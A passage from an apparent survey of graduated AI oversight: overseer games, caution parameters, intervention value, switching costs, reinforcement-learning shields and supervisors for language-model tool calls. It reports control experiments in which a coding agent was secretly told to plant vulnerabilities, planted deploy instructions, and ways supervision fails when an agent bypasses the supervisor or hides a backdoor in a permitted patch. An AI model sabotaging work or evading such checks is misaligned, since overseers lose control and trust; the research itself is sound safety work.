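The robot had stopped using both middle levels by episode 100, but they had been useful because it received all its feedback there. Basich and colleagues don't expect this pattern in every domain, since it reflects the robot's abilities and the burden of assistance in this one. But it shows that a middle mode can be worth having for the information it provides, even if the final plan never uses it. Comparing losses for a single decision would leave out this benefit.

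The robot needed about 275 feedback signals on the fixed route and about 375 when its start and destination varied. The simulated car needed fewer than 60 signals to find the best level in almost 90% of states. Basich and colleagues left experiments with people to later work, so they didn't measure how quickly a robot would learn from operators who tire or change their minds.

### The Oversight Game

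A competence-aware robot predicts a human's responses and plans around them. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the system and the human instead choose at the same time. At each step, a trained agent with a fixed policy proposes an action. A control layer around the agent then chooses to *play* (act alone) or *ask*, while the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*. The proposed action goes ahead unless the control layer asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can keep the action, replace it or shut the system down.

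The human cannot intervene if the agent plays rather than asks. Overman and Bayati excluded forced overrides to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily. The model therefore suits a cooperative agent and does not protect against one that avoids asking. It also has no mild form of restriction, so oversight either takes place or does not, depending on the state.

Their main guarantee is that if the agent gains by acting alone in some state instead of asking, the human doesn't lose by it. It rests on two conditions. First, the interaction must be a *Markov potential game*. This means that there is a shared quantity Φ, the potential, and whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's expected value changes by exactly as much as Φ. The human's value is then Φ plus a remainder U that depends only on the agent's policy. If the agent switches from asking to playing in one state,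 the changes are

Δ(agent's value) = ΔΦ

Δ(human's value) = ΔΦ + ΔU

The second condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, requires ΔU ≥ 0, which means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. If the agent gains from the switch, ΔΦ is at least zero, so the human's value can't fall.

The theorem depends mostly on these conditions. The simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, but then the theorem only means that whatever benefits one player benefits the other. If their rewards differ from a common reward by up to κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.05 per step allows a loss of up to 20.

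A smart-lock example shows what selective oversight can save. A user asks an agent to let in everyone invited by e-mail to a party that starts at 8 p.m. The agent has a 0.8 probability of picking the wrong guests, which would lose 40. Because the user gave no end time, it also has a 0.75 probability of granting access for too long, which would lose another 40. Completing the task earns 30, and a safe partial result earns 27. If someone reviews the guest list, the task has a 30% chance of stopping there, which earns 6. Asking and overseeing each subtract 3, so a reviewed step subtracts 6.

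With no oversight, the expected result is 30 − 32 − 30 = −32. Overman and Bayati give about −18 for overseeing every step and about +21 for overseeing only the two risky ones. The +21 is too high because it comes from 27 − 6, which subtracts 3 instead of 6 for each review and leaves out the chance that the task stops. Calculated the same way as the −18, selective oversight gives between 10.5 and 12.6, depending on whether the finished task counts as partial or complete, so the ranking of the three options stays the same.

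Using the lower figure, selective oversight beats constant oversight by about 28 points, entirely because it skips review of harmless steps such as searching the mailbox. Overman and Bayati set the penalties for review so that selective oversight would be best. If each reviewed step carried a total penalty of 1, constant oversight would score 14.3 and selective oversight 19.0. The advantage of reviewing only the risky states therefore depends heavily on the size of the penalty for human review.

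To test whether agents can learn this selectivity, Overman and Bayati turned 144 tool-use scenarios into similar games. They trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model separately on a shared reward, one as the agent and the other as the human. After training, the agent asked in about 99% of risky states and 4% of safe ones, and the human copy oversaw in nearly 100% of risky states and 3% of safe ones. Their average reward on 30 unseen scenarios rose from about −20 to +8.4.

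A language model is a convenient substitute for a person, but it doesn't get tired or distracted. The risky states were also fairly easy to recognise from their descriptions. In the smart-lock task, the description of the second risky state mentions that the user gave no end time. In practice, an overseer would often have to notice such an omission unaided.

In a small grid world, the overseer could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one, yet the agent and overseer learned to avoid all the danger with oversight on about 28% of steps. When the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking, the agent asked on about 40% of steps and the overseer intervened on about 32%. Random safe moves were a good enough fallback here because the agent could continue towards its goal from wherever they left it.

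### A single parameter for caution

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, developed a method with strengths in between. In Calibrated Collective Oversight, an agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One of them is a cautious baseline, a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring. Several overseers, which can be weaker models or simple programs, then score every action. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i, the penalty for action a in state s is

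Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The penalty measures how differently the overseers rate the action and the baseline. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ · Δ(s, a)

At λ = 0, the agent does whatever it rates highest. As λ rises, actions that the overseers rate very differently from the baseline become less attractive. Beyond some value, the system always chooses the baseline.

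Suppose the purchasing agent proposes a new supplier, with a utility of 10 and a penalty of 6, or an approved supplier, with a utility of 8 and a penalty of 2. The baseline is to repeat last quarter's order, with a utility of 5 and no penalty. The scores are 10 − 6λ, 8 − 2λ and 5. The system uses the new supplier while λ is below 0.5, the approved supplier between 0.5 and 1.5, and last quarter's order above that. The action changes abruptly at 0.5 and 1.5, even though λ varies continuously.

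A continuous parameter also creates a useful middle mode only if the agent has proposed a good enough middle action. If the approved supplier had a utility of only 6, the system would go straight from the new supplier to last quarter's order at λ = 5/6, where both score 5 and the approved supplier scores 4.3. The same kind of test decides whether the approved list has a band of probabilities in Yao's rule.

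The system adjusts λ after each step using the loss it observes, ℓ, which lies between 0 and 1:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will tolerate and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one full violation raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless steps offset one violation.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over n steps is at most

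α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is the value from which the system always chooses the baseline. In the purchasing example, with λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 1.5, the average can exceed the target by at most 0.02 after 300 orders. The bound holds for any sequence of states, even one that an adversary chooses. It does assume that the baseline never causes a loss and that the system observes the loss after each step, although weaker versions allow for noise and delay.

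The current state affects the choice only through the utilities and the overseers' scores, while λ depends on past losses. After several bad orders, the system becomes stricter even with a harmless order if the overseers rate it differently from the baseline. The method therefore partly responds to the state and partly escalates after repeated violations. It learns only from losses that have occurred, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

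The test used 300 real software issues. A coding agent wrote three patches for each issue, each with a different amount of effort. In about half the cases, the agent had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The other two patches were always clean, and the one with the least effort served as the baseline. Ten weaker models scored each patch.

| Policy | Vulnerable patches used | Issues solved | Issues a lottery would solve |
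|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | – |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | – |

The method kept the rate of vulnerable patches near or below the target, but it did only slightly better than choosing at random between the baseline and the most thorough patch, in proportions that produce the same rate of vulnerabilities. At the 5% target, the difference is about two issues out of 300. The last column gives the results of the random choice, calculated from the top and bottom rows.

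A clear drawback of a lottery is that the overseer would need to know in advance how often the thorough patches were vulnerable. Overman and Bayati's method stayed within about two percentage points of its target even when they raised the share of sabotage attempts from 20% to 80% during a run. The main comparison also lacks a policy of always using the medium-effort patch, which never contained a planted vulnerability. Including that policy would have shown whether using the scores was any better than simply choosing the middle option every time.

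The results were better in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text-based game in which players can gain by lying or causing harm. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%. The average reward was 55.5, compared with 54.0 for the unrestricted agent and 35.0 for the baseline. Good behaviour often led to high rewards in this game, so the agent gave up little reward by being cautious.

### Equal risk, different remedies

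An overseer that monitors an agent usually estimates how likely the agent is to fail and intervenes when the estimate crosses a threshold. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that the overseer also has to know whether intervening would improve the outcome, because the estimate only describes what happens if the agent continues.

They define the *failure probability* in state s as the chance that the agent ends with a utility of zero or less if it continues. The *intervention advantage* of mode m is

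τ(s, m) = V(s, m) − V(s, continue)

where V is the intervention value, with costs included. Imagine two runs, each with an estimated failure risk of 0.82. In one, the agent has overlooked an object that a stronger model would find. In the other, it has already destroyed something it needed, so nobody can complete the task. The overseer should hand over the first run and stop the second, because a handover there would only add to the cost.

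The purchasing company can have the same problem with its approved list. Suppose that two orders each have a 0.8 probability of being good. For one, the doubt is about whether the supplier is genuine, and for the other, whether the employee gave the right part number. The list protects against fraudulent suppliers, but an approved supplier will deliver the wrong part just as readily as any other. With the losses used for Yao's rule, except that the list no longer reduces the loss of 20 from a wrong part, the expected losses are:

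| | Doubtful supplier | Doubtful part number |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Restrict | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Override | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The company should restrict the first order and send the second to the buyer, who will check the part number. If the company sees only the probability of 0.8 and the two kinds of order are equally common, its best policy is to restrict both, at an average loss of 3.0. It could reduce the average loss to 2.2 by telling them apart. Better calibration can't achieve this reduction, because the probability was already exactly right.

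An intermediate risk score therefore doesn't by itself justify an intermediate intervention. For the order with the doubtful part number, restriction isn't the best option at any probability, because it leads to a larger loss than allowing the order if the order is good and the same loss if it is bad. Yao's rule could use one number because it applied the same losses to all orders. A company can keep the rule if it uses a separate loss table for each kind of doubt, much as CATWAY distinguishes ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe instructions.

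To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues needed the results of actions that an overseer had not taken. Ordinary logs don't include these, so when an overseer hands over a task, there is no record of whether the agent would have succeeded alone. The researchers therefore replayed recorded runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They returned the simulation to a point in the run, checked that each replayed step matched the original, and then tried every option from there: letting the agent continue, having an idealised expert take over, or stopping the run. The overseer learned from these branches during development. In use, it had only the history up to the current point and chose once.

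In the central experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only what the overseer learned to predict. Every version received the same 26 features of the history and used the same kind of statistical model. Each version used two thresholds to turn its prediction into a choice, except the last one in the table, which made two predictions and needed a different decision rule.

| What the overseer learned to predict | Mean regret over 26 runs |
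|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| The result of continuing | 0.451 |
| The advantage of handing over | 0.152 |
| Whether handing over would succeed | 0.124 |
| The result of handing over | 0.094 |
| The results of both | 0.069 |

When the overseer learned to predict the result of handing over rather than whether the agent would fail, regret fell from 0.513 to 0.094. In a second set of eight runs, mostly at points in the middle of a task, it fell from 0.295 to 0.098.

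Judging when to hand over by its advantage over continuing worked slightly worse than judging by the result of handing over alone, because stopping was also an option. If continuing is worth −1.05 and handing over −0.90, handing over has an advantage of 0.15, but stopping, which is worth zero, is better than both. An overseer with several options has to compare the values of all of them.

Recalibrating a risk score doesn't help, because it changes the numbers but keeps the states in the same order, so any cut-off on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one. Where the predicted failure probability was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and stopping in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed together along the scale. For a related confidence score, a standard recalibration method reduced the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318.

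Zhang and colleagues then tested overseers that could hand tasks over to GPT-5.4, using 300 new ALFWorld tasks. The overseer that relied on predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% succeeded. The one that had learned from the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% succeeded. Handing over every task had a 40% success rate, so more intervention didn't mean more success.

Each task scored 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for stopping, minus small penalties for steps and handovers. The better overseer scored 0.166 more per task than the failure-based one, but only 0.030 more than stopping every task at the first decision. The failure-based overseer therefore did worse than not attempting the tasks. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from stopping hopeless runs sooner.

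The gains were much smaller on two sets of reasoning tasks, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its work and answer again. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several texts, regret fell from 0.436 to 0.417, a drop that could be due to chance.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues replaced the check with one that always gave the correct answer. The gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the original check was too weak for its timing to matter. On HotpotQA, it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, probably because the failure score already contained most of what the overseer needed.

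These experiments provide little evidence on whether middle modes are useful, since the main options were to continue, hand over the rest of the task or stop. The weaker interventions they include give some reason for caution. When the expert could act for only two or three steps, predicting the result of its help was no longer better than predicting the agent's failure. Only the overseer that predicted both still did better than predicting failure alone. In a small pilot, at most one of eight cases went better when the agent was prompted to repair its own work than when it was allowed to continue. A mild intervention is of little use if it can't correct the problem, so an overseer needs evidence about that particular intervention.

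Gathering such evidence by trying both continuing and handing over from a given point takes about twice the resources of continuing alone, but this may be manageable. In a separate ALFWorld test with four options, including letting the same model plan again, running a quarter of the additional branches preserved 92% of the gain.

### The cost of changing modes

Even with perfect estimates, an overseer shouldn't always switch to the mode with the best value for the current step, because switching itself takes work. A person who takes over has to understand the situation first. If the purchasing company restricts its agent to the approved list, the agent may have to discard offers and request new ones, and it has to resume its work when the restriction ends.

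*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes the costs of changing control in a model where either a human or an automatic controller is in charge. Each change costs h for the human and a for the automation. When the human is in charge, control passes to the automation only if the expected future cost of automatic control is lower than that of human control by at least h + a.

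In the other direction, the model allows for a human who doesn't always follow through. If the automation hasn't asked for help, an attempt to take over succeeds with probability p but incurs a penalty of h either way. The expected benefit is p · D, so the attempt is worthwhile once D reaches h/p. If the automation also requests a handover, control passes with certainty, but the team incurs both penalties.

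With h = 2, a = 1 and p = 0.8, the human should keep control until the automation is better by 3, and take it back once the human is better by 2.5. Between those points, control should stay where it is. When D is 1, for example, the human should keep control if they already have it and otherwise leave it with the automation. The best mode therefore depends on the current mode as well as the state of the world, which is why a competence-aware system includes the previous level in its planning state.

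The same reasoning supports separate thresholds for entering and leaving each mode in a graduated scheme. Engineers call this *hysteresis*. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that small changes around 20 don't keep switching the boiler on and off.

In the purchasing example, restriction is better than free ordering when the probability that an order is good is below 18/19, or about 0.947. Suppose the monitor's estimates of this probability for four successive orders are 0.95, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.94. An overseer with a single threshold would switch modes at every order. It would gain very little, because the expected losses of the two modes differ by only 0.05 at 0.95 and 0.14 at 0.94.

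Now suppose that each change costs 1.9 and a mode typically lasts for ten orders, so the cost is 0.19 per order. The expected loss from allowing minus that from restricting is 18 − 19p. The company should enter the restriction when this difference is above 0.19, and leave when it is below −0.19. The thresholds become

enter restriction: p < 0.937

leave restriction: p > 0.957

None of the four estimates crosses either threshold, so the agent stays in whichever mode it was in. The loss from staying in the slightly worse mode inside the gap is small, at most 0.19 per order. The overseer still responds immediately to a larger change, so it restricts the agent if the estimate falls to 0.8.

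Switching costs also limit the use of a middle mode for isolated cases. At p = 5/6, where the approved list has its largest advantage over the other two options, it saves about 2.17 compared with allowing the order. Entering and leaving the restriction costs 3.8, so restricting the agent for a single doubtful order among ordinary ones isn't worthwhile. Restricting it for two such orders in a row would save about 4.33, enough to justify the switch. A restriction that applies to one order without changing the agent's settings wouldn't have this problem.

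With three modes, the company needs one pair of thresholds for switching between allowing and restricting, another pair for switching between restricting and overriding, and a rule for switching directly between allowing and overriding. If orders are quickly becoming more suspicious, a company that restricts the agent first and overrides it soon afterwards pays for two changes instead of one.

The gap doesn't have to be symmetrical. If the company fears a late restriction more than an unnecessary one, it can keep the entry threshold at 0.947 and raise only the exit threshold, for example to 0.967. The agent then loses its freedom as early as before but needs stronger evidence to regain it. Setting a minimum time in each mode also prevents flicker, but it can keep the overseer in the wrong mode, so it should never delay an emergency override.

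## Restricting the actions of control and reinforcement-learning agents

An overseer that recalculates its restrictions for every action avoids the drawbacks of switching modes. Control engineers build such overseers, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. One example is a *shield*, a program between a learned agent and its surroundings that checks actions against a model of what is safe and blocks any that fail.

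### What a shield checks

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines the check as a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if the shield can prove that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The shield may reject a safe action that it can't prove safe, but it never accepts an unsafe one, provided that its model covers everything the real system can do.

The shield must do more than rule out an accident in the next step. Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a shelf 2.5 metres away. It brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If it holds its speed for another half second, it hits nothing, but only 1.5 metres remain and it can no longer avoid the shelf. The shield therefore accepts an action only if every state that might follow also has a safe action. An agent that starts in a state with a safe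 action will always have one available.

The shield either allows or blocks each command, but how much it restricts the agent depends on the state. The agent can act freely in an open hall, where almost every command passes, but has few options in a narrow aisle. If only one command passes, the shield has in effect overridden the agent.

### One command, three treatments

Suppose the robot can steer from −30 degrees (left) to 30 degrees (right). In its current aisle, only angles between −12 and 12 are safe, and the agent's proposed angle is 20.

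With *replacement*, the shield swaps the agent's command for a safe one if the command fails the check. The substitute doesn't depend on the agent's choice. It can come from a trusted fail-safe controller, which here might steer straight ahead at 0 degrees, or the shield can pick a safe angle at random. Replacement is the one-step override described earlier.

With *projection*, as in many safety filters, the shield moves the command to the nearest safe one, which here is 12 degrees. In general, it looks for the safe action â that minimises

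dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

This requires a meaningful distance between actions. There is a nearest safe steering angle, but there may be no nearest safe supplier.

With *masking*, the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. This is simple if the agent picks from a fixed list. Suppose it would steer at −10 degrees with probability 0.05, 0 with probability 0.15, 10 with probability 0.30 and 20 with probability 0.50. If 20 degrees is unsafe, the mask deletes it and divides the other probabilities by their sum of 0.50, so they become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

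Masking is harder when the agent can choose any value in a range. Krasowski and colleagues proposed squeezing the whole range into the safe one. The safe range here is 24 degrees wide and the full range 60, so the shield multiplies every command by 0.4. The agent's 20 degrees become 8. Unlike the other methods, this also changes commands that were already safe:

| Treatment | Agent commands 20° (unsafe) | Agent commands 10° (safe) |
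|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the fail-safe controller | 0° | 10° |
| Projection | 12° | 10° |
| Masking by rescaling | 8° | 4° |

The rescaling works only if the safe range has the same centre as the full one. If the robot were close to the right-hand shelf and could safely steer only between −20 and 4, the shield would have to use the range from −4 to 4 and give up most of the safe angles.

### The 2022 benchmark

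Krasowski and colleagues were the first to test all three methods against one another. They used two small simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone in position despite random disturbances. The drone moved only in a vertical plane. They trained agents with five standard algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one choosing actions from a continuous range and the other from a fixed list. They trained each configuration ten times, and all three methods used the same set of safe states.

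None of the shielded agents violated the safety limits. Differences in performance were clearer in the drone task. The table gives results after training for four of the algorithms, with unsafe actions replaced by random safe ones. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Replacement: reward | Replacement: actions changed | Projection: reward | Projection: actions changed | Masking: reward |
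|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | 23% | −0.31 | 47% | −0.43 |
| PPO, fixed list | −0.13 | 2% | −0.34 | 46% | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | 12% | −0.25 | 26% | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | 0% | −0.09 | 12% | −0.15 |

With SAC, replacement had a reward of −0.15 and changed 5% of actions, while projection had a reward of −0.20 and changed 52%. Masking has no comparable intervention rate because the agent never issues an unsafe command, so Krasowski and colleagues measured the size of the safe range instead.

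Replacement had the best average reward, but projection did best with continuous PPO and masking did best with TD3. Rewards also varied widely between test episodes. For example, replacement's reward of −0.13 with the fixed-list PPO has a standard deviation of 0.16.

The difference in intervention rates was more consistent. Projection intervened far more often, even though it changes each command as little as possible. One likely reason is that it leaves the system at the edge of the safe range. A robot that steers at 12 degrees instead of 20 still heads towards the shelf as sharply as the shield permits, so it has fewer safe angles at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues saw safe options shrink this way in their experiments and suggested that future versions move commands slightly inside the safe range.

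An overseer's mildest correction of a single action may therefore not be the mildest way to treat the whole task. The benchmark doesn't show whether restricting is better than overriding, because no version handed the rest of the task to a trusted controller.

The quality of the fallback mattered less than one might expect. Random safe actions earned more reward than the fail-safe controller with TD3, SAC and fixed-list PPO (−0.13 versus −0.34 for fixed-list PPO), but less with continuous PPO. Random safe moves also worked well in the grid world of *The Oversight Game*, but they would be a poor fallback for a surgical robot. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of energy systems in which the fail-safe version performed better.

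The unshielded agents show how much the restriction itself contributed. Unshielded continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had rewards between −0.86 and −0.90 and violation rates of 94% to 96%. Unshielded fixed-list PPO had a reward of −0.11 and no violations after training, so in that case the shield made training safe but brought no visible benefit afterwards. All these figures come from agents that received no penalty for needing correction, though such a penalty often improved the results because correction also affects what an agent learns.

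Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods' computational demands only in theory. Fail-safe replacement takes the same amount of computation however many actions there are, because the shield needs only one safe action. Masking a fixed list takes computation in proportion to the list's length, because the shield checks every entry. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at each step. This is manageable for simple constraints, but small rounding errors sometimes left the problem without a solution, and the shield then needed a fail-safe controller anyway. Krasowski and colleagues recommended replacement for continuous actions and found masking easy to use with fixed lists. They advised against projection unless the designer already has a suitable controller.

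*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists several later advances. Carr and colleagues (2023) built shields for agents that see only part of their surroundings, a case the benchmark left out. Banerjee and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed fail-safe action with a planner that also tries to make progress on the task. Corsi and colleagues (2024) used a verification program to find the regions where a trained agent could be unsafe and activated the shield only in those regions. Brorholt and colleagues (2025) made shields practical for groups of agents by dividing the safety problem into parts.

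### Forbidding only what safety requires

Any shield can be safe if it forbids enough, so a designer also needs to know how little it can forbid while remaining safe. Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded in the 1980s, provides a way to work this out for systems that change through separate events, such as a machine starting or a part breaking. A *supervisor* can forbid only the events called controllable, which exclude breakdowns, customers' decisions and test results.

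The designer lists the forbidden states and the states in which a task counts as finished. A program then works backwards:

1. It removes the forbidden states.
2. It removes every state from which an uncontrollable event could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes.
3. It removes every state from which the task can no longer finish, then returns to the previous step, because these removals may have made other states unsafe.

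The supervisor permits every controllable event that leads to one of the remaining states. It is *maximally permissive*, meaning no other supervisor can permit an event this one forbids and still guarantee both safety and a way to finish. If the starting state was removed, no supervisor can guarantee both.

In October 2026, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, applied this theory to the tool calls of language-model agents. The model proposes a call, and a separate program checks whether the call is possible and permitted in the current state. That state records what has already happened and what the agent has used up, which a plain permission list does not. An approval, for example, is a mark that the agent spends when it deploys a piece of software:

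unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals given − deployments ≥ 0

One approval therefore permits one deployment. If a document that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to deploy immediately, the program refuses the call, however persuasive the text is, because there is no unused approval.

### When a safe task can't be finished

Gu and Zhu worked through the example of an agent that releases software. The agent writes a patch, has it tested and scanned, gets a human's approval and starts the rollout. The company's deployment system then completes the rollout by itself. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze.

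Once a rollout has started, an incident may occur and the deployment system may then finish the rollout, putting a release live during a freeze. The supervisor can prevent neither event, so every state with a rollout under way is unsafe. A safe supervisor must therefore never let a rollout start, and the company's agent would follow every rule but never release anything.

The formal requirement that a task can always finish may not reveal the problem, because in this model a task also counts as finished if the tests fail or the reviewer rejects the patch. An approval that nobody can use would leave the task stuck, so the supervisor can meet the requirement by forbidding the reviewer to approve. If the model treats approval more realistically, as a human decision that the supervisor can't forbid, no supervisor satisfies both requirements.

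Gu and Zhu's remedy is to split the rollout into two phases. The deployment system only prepares the release, and a separate command publishes it. The supervisor can refuse that command during a freeze and permit it afterwards. The system can now reach 32 states, and the supervisor has to exclude only the two in which a release went live during a freeze.

Restricting an agent depends on there being an action to restrict at the right moment. A designer who finds that only a complete ban on an irreversible action is safe may be able to create a middle option by splitting the action into a step that prepares it and a step that commits to it.

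### Fewer prohibitions, more refusals

A maximally permissive supervisor forbids as little as possible in each state, but it can still hinder an agent more than a stricter supervisor would. Suppose an agent can fix a fault straight away or first open a discussion thread that contains a planted instruction to deploy. The permissive supervisor lets the agent open the thread, which is safe because the supervisor will refuse any premature deployment. But an agent that has read the instruction may repeatedly ask to deploy, and each refusal requires another call to the language model.

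Let a be the probability that the agent chooses to open the thread, and b the probability that, once there, it requests the forbidden deployment instead of moving on. Gu and Zhu's formulas give the expected number of refusals:

permit the thread: ab/(1 − b)

forbid the thread: a/(1 − a)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the permissive supervisor refuses 4.5 requests on average and the stricter one refuses only 1. If the planted instruction seldom works and b is 0.2, the permissive supervisor refuses 0.125 requests on average, so it is the better choice. As with projection in the drone task, the smallest restriction now may lead to more restrictions later.

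Gu and Zhu derive a rule for the best compromise. To minimise model calls, the supervisor should also forbid a safe action if the agent would need more calls to finish from the resulting state than from the present one. Under this rule, the release agent should run the security scan before the tests if the probability that it requests a premature deployment after the tests is above 43/60, or about 72%.

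The rule needs an estimate of what the agent will propose, and it assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next. A real agent may learn from a refusal, repeat the same request forever or give up. A wrong estimate can't make the supervisor unsafe, because the rule only adds prohibitions, but it can make the agent need many more calls. If a is actually 0.99 and b is 0.01, but the designer estimates them at 0.5 and 0.99, the supervisor will forbid the thread, and the agent will need 100 calls on average instead of 2.

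### Setting a risk threshold

Gu and Zhu's supervisor treats everything that can happen as something that will. It would forbid a rollout even if only one in a million coincided with an incident. A probabilistic shield can permit such an action, because it forbids only actions whose risk is above a threshold δ. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′)

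The sum runs over all states s′ that might follow. P is the probability of reaching s′, and r(s′) is the probability of a violation from there if the agent behaves as safely as it can.

Suppose a robot has three routes across a loading dock. On the route along the edge, it falls with probability 0.03, and if it doesn't fall, it reaches a place where the remaining risk is 0.01. The total risk on this route is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 0.04. The risk is 0.004 on a route one metre further from the edge and 0.0002 through a back corridor.

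| Threshold δ | Routes the shield permits |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | All three |
| 0.01 | One metre in, corridor |
| 0.001 | Corridor |
| 0.0001 | None passes, so the shield permits only the least risky, the corridor |

Changing the threshold can thus move the shield from allowing everything to fixing the route. The restriction changes only when the threshold crosses the risk of one of the routes, much as the choice of supplier changed abruptly with the caution parameter λ. Lowering the threshold below 0.0002 has no further effect, and the robot then runs a higher risk than the designer specified.

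The threshold also applies to each action, not to the whole task. The risk calculation assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent can take another permitted risk at the next step. Suppose each step along an edge has a 0.01 probability of a fall, and a robot that doesn't fall can still retreat to safety. A threshold of 0.01 then permits every step, and after 100 steps the probability that the robot has fallen is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A designer who wants to limit risk over the whole task therefore needs a much lower threshold or a running total of the risk taken.

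Pranger and Könighofer tested masking shields in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds that they extended with hazards. In one, the agent had to reach a goal by crossing slippery tiles next to lava, with a 0.1 probability of slipping north or south. They compared shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 against no shield, averaging five training runs for each. With either threshold, the shield kept the agent away from the lava with few accidents, and the agent earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

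In another grid world, an opponent patrolled the grid. The shield was designed for the opponent's worst-case moves and had a threshold of zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal without being caught, while the unshielded agent's reward stayed low and the opponent caught it more and more often.

These conditions favour the shield because the software generated the safety model directly from the grid world, giving the shielded agent exact knowledge of dangers that the unshielded one had to discover. The experiments still show that a restriction needn't reduce performance. If it removes mainly bad options, the agent can spend its training on the task. The experiments don't include an overseer that takes control near the lava, so they can't show whether masking is better than overriding.

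### When the model is wrong

Outside a simulation, someone has to build the model. Pranger and Könighofer's shields work only for small numbers of states, because the software lists every state individually. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one of the most general methods for continuous systems becomes impractical above about four variables, and even their simplified drone has six. Designers therefore leave out whatever seems irrelevant to safety, and another program translates the agent's observations into the simpler model's states, but either step can introduce errors.

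Some errors allow harm. Gu and Zhu give the example of a program that mistakes a command to delete the production database for one that deletes a test copy. The supervisor correctly permits deleting the test copy, but the agent deletes the production database. The guarantee also fails if the agent can reach a tool without going through the supervisor, or if nobody reports an incident to the supervisor. It also doesn't cover the content of a permitted action, such as a hidden backdoor in a patch.

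Other errors make the shield forbid good actions. Suppose a delivery robot is halfway across a road, where driving on carries no penalty, reversing carries a penalty of 5 and waiting carries a penalty of 50. An outdated map shows a barrier on the far pavement, so the shield forbids driving on, and the robot incurs a penalty of at least 5. If a cyclist behind it also rules out reversing, the robot has to wait in the road. Falling back on the least risky action doesn't help, because the shield calculates that risk from the same map.

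An automatic override that relied on the map would fail in the same way, but a remote driver with a camera could see that the path is clear. Overriding is better than restricting in such a state because the driver has information that the model lacks.

Caution in the model makes this kind of error more likely. A shield that must never accept an unsafe action has to reject whatever it can't prove safe, so it rejects more good actions when the model is less precise. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious check may leave a car with no option but to stand at the side of the road. Designers can reduce this caution by using data to narrow the range of disturbances that the model allows for, but this weakens the guarantee if the data don't include a rare disturbance.

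An overseer can sometimes detect that its model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2018), whose work Krasowski and colleagues review, added a monitor that compares each observed change with the changes the model allows. In Gu and Zhu's design, the system stops all further tool calls and alerts a human if an event occurs that the model rules out. Both checks rely only on what the system observes, so neither would reveal that the model wrongly forbids a good action if the agent never gets to try it.

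Such a mistake is easier to notice with replacement or projection than with masking, because the same rejected command appears repeatedly in the log, which may prompt someone to check the map. A masked agent never issues the command, but the designer can keep this evidence by also recording which action the agent would have preferred without the mask.

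## What an agent learns when it is corrected partly or wholly

An agent that learns by trial and error learns from a record of the states it met, the actions it took and the results. When an overseer changes the agent's actions, it also changes this record. The agent no longer sees what its worst choices would have led to, and some of the recorded results come from actions it never chose. A correction can therefore be right for the current step and still teach the agent the wrong lesson.

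### Whose action gets the credit

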